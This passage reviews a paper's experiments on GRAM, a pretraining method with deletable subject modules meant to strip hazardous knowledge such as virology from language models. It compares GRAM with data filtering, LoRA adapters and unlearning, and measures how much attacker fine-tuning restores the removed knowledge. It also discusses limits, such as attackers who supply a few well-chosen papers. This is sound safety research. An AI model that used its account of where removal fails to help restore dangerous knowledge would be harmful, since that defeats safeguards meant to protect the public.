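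| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.01 |
| GRAM | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.08 |

According to the paper, FT-Full, which fine-tunes a separate copy of the whole model for each subject, performed about as well as GRAM and FT-LoRA. But a developer using it would have to store and run five full models. MaxEnt, the unlearning method, had the lowest score on the removed subjects until fine-tuning nearly doubled it.

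Half of the virology batches also updated GRAM's core, so the core trained on about 60 million tokens of virology, counting repeats. Deleting the modules still lowered GRAM's score on removed subjects almost to that of the filtered models, probably because the modules had left the core little error to learn from. After fine-tuning, however, GRAM scored 0.63 and the filtered models 0.58, a gap larger than the uncertainty, so the core seems to have kept some knowledge that fine-tuning could restore.

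GRAM's lead over filtering on the kept subjects is less impressive than it looks. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four subjects, since each can help with the others. But GRAM's training also sampled the special texts at three or four times their share of the data, and the paper mentions no such repetition for the filtered models. Uniform accumulation probably lowered the filtered models' scores too, since it lowered an ordinary model's score on these subjects in the 200-million-parameter test.

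The effect of removal also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. If a removed subject's score hardly depends on which other module is on, the averages imply a score of about 0.69 on virology with its module off. Removal was therefore nearly complete for Lisp but quite modest for the three scientific subjects.

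The masks probably didn't cause this, because the filtered models had nearly the same average. The cybersecurity data included papers on operating systems and computer networks, and a model can learn a good deal about those from ordinary code and web pages. A developer who deleted the cybersecurity module would still have a model that predicts such papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training.

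### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, using about 20 tokens of general text per parameter and always 1% of that amount for text on the special subjects. All the versions compared kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The table covers five of the seven sizes, and each cell shows the compute ratio on the removed subjects before and after fine-tuning.

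| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | FT-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.70 → 1.09 | 0.65 → 1.02 |
| 200 million | 0.54 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.78 |
| 800 million | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

GRAM and FT-LoRA stayed close to filtering at every model size, and removal improved with size for all three. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text. They think a larger model also learns more of what is specific to a subject, so it loses more when texts on that subject are missing. On general text, GRAM scored between 0.90 and 0.96, usually two or three points below filtering.

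In their blog post, Roland and colleagues describe the decline as one in virology. But these versions kept virology, and the 800-million-parameter figures match the average for the other three subjects. Lisp can't account for the whole decline, because its score was already close to zero at 800 million parameters. Even if it had reached zero at five billion, cybersecurity and nuclear physics would have averaged 0.63, down from about 0.71.

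According to the blog post, larger models also remain better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The baseline with five billion parameters used nearly 40 times as much training compute as the one with 800 million, so a ratio of 0.42 on the larger model corresponds to over 30 times as much compute as a ratio of 0.49 on the smaller one. A larger model could therefore exceed a dangerous level of virology skill after deletion, even with a lower compute ratio.

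Resistance to fine-tuning improved even more, but the test also became easier to withstand because the attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That was over a fifth of the 50-million-parameter baseline's training data for each subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest baseline's. These results don't show what would happen if the attacker's data grew with the model.

At two and five billion parameters, each method had only one run. Scores on the removed subjects fall by much more than scores varied between runs at smaller sizes, so the decline is probably real. Differences of one or two points between the methods are not reliable.

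One result at five billion parameters is a clear outlier. GRAM scored 1.51 on virology with the module on, while filtering scored 1.01 and FT-LoRA 1.05. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the switch to heterogeneous accumulation in the largest run. They still oversampled the special texts, which only uniform accumulation had required. They believe a properly tuned run would match filtering, but they haven't trained one. The 1.51 figure also depends on extrapolating the baseline's learning curve well past the end of its training.

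### Adapters added after training

FT-LoRA is GRAM's strongest rival because it avoids both leakage and dependence without masking anything during pretraining. The core trains on general data only and stays frozen while the adapters train. If $W$ is one of the core's weight matrices, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In the 800-million-parameter model, $W$ has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, or about 10 million. $B$ has 128 columns and $A$ has 128 rows, so together they have about one million entries. Fine-tuning changes only $B$ and $A$, using special texts mixed with an equal amount of general text. Deleting $B$ and $A$ restores the original core exactly, and if the labels are accurate, that core has never learned from special texts.

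FT-LoRA removed the subjects slightly better than GRAM at all seven sizes, scoring lower on them both before and after fine-tuning, but its score on general text was also one or two points lower each time. Its core is essentially a filtered model with slightly less training, which would explain both differences. For a developer with accurate labels who needs only one special subject at a time, these experiments give little reason to prefer GRAM.

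However, the setting may have favoured adapters. Special texts made up 1% of the data, so fine-tuning the adapters took roughly 2.5% of the compute and left nearly all the rest for training the core. On the children's stories, the four special topics made up about a twelfth of the data, and each batch of them came with two batches of general stories, so fine-tuning took about a quarter of the run. This helps explain FT-LoRA's lower score on general stories.

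An adapter also has limited capacity. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that LoRA may fall behind when fine-tuning is longer, and they expect that more special data or repeated passes through it could make the methods' results differ. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that learning a subject after pretraining may work less well than learning it during pretraining. There was no sign of this at 800 million parameters, where FT-LoRA did as well as GRAM on the kept subjects.

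Using adapters instead of added neurons made little difference in the 100-million-parameter test, where all modules had the same number of parameters. This was true even for modules added after the core was trained. The results therefore depend mainly on whether the module trains with the core or after it.

### Several modules at once

A customer might need both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM trains with at most one module on, except in the experiment with missing labels, and FT-LoRA trains each adapter separately. Roland and colleagues tested the 800-million-parameter models with all four modules on together.

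| Compute ratio on | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | FT-LoRA, virology only | FT-LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

GRAM performed much better than FT-LoRA on the combination. The paper describes GRAM's performance on kept subjects as constant, which is slightly too strong, since it fell by four points on virology and six on general text, though both drops are within the uncertainty. FT-LoRA lost 17 points on virology and 19 on general text, far more than the uncertainty.

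Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference, but GRAM's forward mask may contribute to it. During training, one module is on for a fifth of the general text, so the core can learn to work with each module's output, and each module learns to hurt performance on general text as little as possible. FT-LoRA's adapters also train on general text, but their core is already frozen and can't adjust to them. One test would be to train GRAM without ever running a module on general text, then turn on all four.

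GRAM also did better than FT-LoRA when labels were missing, but the project page reports a fine-tuning result that isn't in the paper. With half the labels missing, fine-tuning raised GRAM's score on the removed subjects from 0.60 to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 and FT-LoRA at about 0.86. GRAM still had the lowest score, but its lead over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09. Part of its low score right after deletion must have come from something that brief fine-tuning could repair, such as the core's dependence on the modules.

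### Up to twenty modules

Four subjects are too few to show whether a model can hold many modules, so Roland and colleagues returned to the children's stories and trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 special topics. The special topics always made up 20% of the training text in total. Every model used the same number of parameters on a story, however many modules it had, because the modules for other topics stayed off.

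The score on general stories stayed at about 0.88, and the score on kept topics at about 0.9. Removal became weaker as the number of topics grew. The score on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning, and from about 0.71 to 0.84 after it. With twenty modules, kept topics therefore scored only about 0.06 higher than removed topics once an attacker had fine-tuned the model.

Roland and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text. Each topic had 5% of the training text when there were four topics but only 1% when there were twenty, so each module had less to learn from. The choice of topics could also matter, because some are much easier to predict after training on other stories. In their main experiment on these stories, a model trained only on general stories scored 0.64 on stories about deadlines and 0.90 on stories about bygone eras. Without filtered models for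 the same sets of topics, it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the number of modules.

### The complete model before deletion

Trusted customers would use the model with its module on, so the model also has to be good at the special subject. GRAM nearly matched the baseline in virology when its virology module was on. SGTM did worse in biology, with a compute penalty of 85% in its strict setting and 30% in the looser one.

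After deletion, the looser version's knowledge of biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, compared with 5% for the weakly filtered model. Shilov and colleagues consider this a promising start for offering two versions of a model, but they have not looked for the best settings.

GRAM has two advantages here. Its modules are larger relative to the core than SGTM's strict module, and its core also learns from half of the special batches, so the core can support the module with some knowledge of the subject. The two experiments used different data and converted loss into compute differently, so we can't tell from them which advantage matters more.

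### Use outside the experiments

Roland and colleagues measured only prediction loss, which they regard as a good indicator of performance on real tasks. They don't know what happens when the model is trained further to follow instructions or with reinforcement learning, as developers normally do before release. Such training could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and module. For example, if all modules are on during this training, the core might start to depend on them. Training every version separately would avoid that, but it would give up some of the savings from a single run.

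On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues raise a more basic limit. They ask whether some dangerous capabilities are so closely tied to useful ones that even filtering can't separate them. If so, a developer would have to either leave some dangerous knowledge of virology in the model or lose some useful knowledge of biology.

A capable model might also recover what a developer removed. In the discussion of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues on LessWrong, an online forum, someone asked whether GRAM remains useful once models can keep learning after release or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that filtering has the same problem, but that both methods still help for two reasons. If someone gives a model large amounts of virology to read, a developer who runs the model on its own servers can monitor that text and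 intervene. The model also has to process perhaps millions of tokens to regain what it would otherwise have known from the start.

The argument about monitoring works only while the developer controls the model. Roland and colleagues also suggest deleting dangerous modules before releasing a model's parameters to the public, after which nobody can monitor what people give the model to read. Even on the developer's servers, monitoring relies on classifiers, whose weaknesses are part of the reason for removing knowledge. The argument about cost applies more generally, but its strength depends on how much knowledge the attacker needs. Rebuilding a broad knowledge of virology would take a lot of reading, but a few well-chosen papers might be enough for one task, so deletion gives the least protection against an attacker who already knows which papers to supply.
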